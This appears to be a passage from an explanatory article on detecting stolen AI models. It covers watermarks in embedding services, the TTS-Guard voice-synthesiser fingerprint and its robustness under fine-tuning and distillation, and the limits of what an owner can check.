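Embeddings contain no words to choose between, so the owner has to shift the vectors themselves. In *Are You Copying My Model?* (2023), Peng, Yi and colleagues picked a secret set of moderately common words and a secret target vector *e*ₜ. When a customer's text contains some of these words, the service moves its vector *e* a little towards the target:

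*e*′ = [(1 − *q*) · *e* + *q* · *e*ₜ] / ‖(1 − *q*) · *e* + *q* · *e*ₜ‖,

where *q* grows with the number of secret words in the text. Suppose the original vector is (1, 0), the target is (0, 1) and *q* is 0.25. The service returns (0.95, 0.32), whose cosine with the target is 0.32 instead of 0. A copy trained on many such vectors learns the same shift. To test a suspect encoder, the owner compares its vectors for texts with many secret words to its vectors for texts with none, and checks whether the first group lies closer to the target.

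A larger shift is easier to detect in a copy but distorts honest customers' search results more. Using a single target is also a weakness, because an attacker can find and suppress the direction that the marked vectors share. Shetty, Teng and colleagues (2024) showed this in *WARDEN* and proposed using several targets instead. Researchers are still working on more robust marks, for instance in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*.

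### A fingerprint for synthetic voices

A watermark in a recording may not survive in a model trained on it, so Yue and colleagues designed TTS-Guard to test how a speech synthesiser behaves. It applies to systems that imitate a voice from a sample recording. The owner picks two people with similar voices, A and B, and adds faint noise to a recording of A. The noise is designed to make the owner's synthesiser, and models derived from it, produce speech that sounds more like B. An unrelated synthesiser should still imitate A.

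On five public systems, the protected model produced the voice closer to B in 96.4% of attempts, while unrelated models did so in 5.8%. To test a suspect service, the owner sends it the prepared recording with 20 random texts and counts how many results are closer to B. The test assumes that an unrelated model has a 50% chance of producing such a result each time, and it flags the suspect at 14 or more. Under that assumption, an unrelated model would be flagged in 5.8% of tests, which matches the error rate for single attempts only by coincidence.

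Yue and colleagues report that the full test flagged 99.8% of derived models, but also 4.7% of unrelated ones. With 40 texts and a stricter threshold, it flagged at most 0.5% of unrelated models. These false-positive rates are surprisingly high if unrelated models really match in only 5.8% of attempts, since they would then almost never reach 14 matches in 20. Either the trials assumed the coin toss, or a model's errors on the same recording tend to occur together. In the latter case, sending more texts would add less evidence than it seems to.

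The fingerprint weakened when the thief changed the model:

| Change to the stolen model | Matches |
|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | 93% |
| Storing parameters with only 4 bits | 86% |
| Removing half of the parameters | 82% |
| Distillation into a new model | 62% |
| 4-bit storage and heavy fine-tuning on other speakers | 46% |

Distillation is the case closest to extraction. A rate of 62% is above chance, but a model that matches in 62% of independent attempts would reach 14 matches out of 20 only about 31% of the time, so the owner would miss most such copies. Detection may be even less reliable for a model copied through queries, because Yue and colleagues assume that the thief starts with a leaked file and keeps its speaker encoder. Someone who trains a different synthesiser on purchased speech might not reproduce the weakness that the fingerprint exploits. If the new system offers only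 a fixed list of voices, the owner cannot submit the recording.

### Innocent matches and hidden copies

A match can also mislead even when the statistics are sound. A mark in a model shows that the model learned from marked answers, but not who collected those answers or whether collecting them broke a contract. Chatbot answers circulate widely on the internet, so a developer who gathers web text may train on them unknowingly. Many of the transcripts OpenAI collected to train Whisper, for instance, came from other speech recognisers. If those recognisers had watermarked their text, Whisper might have acquired the mark even though OpenAI tried to remove such transcripts.

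An owner can find a mark only by examining the copy's outputs. To check for planted wrong answers, marked embeddings or the voice fingerprint, the owner must send chosen inputs to the suspect model. For a text watermark, the owner needs only enough published text from the copy. If a company uses a copy only internally, the owner can neither query it nor read its output, and would need other evidence, such as account records, or a court order for access to the model.
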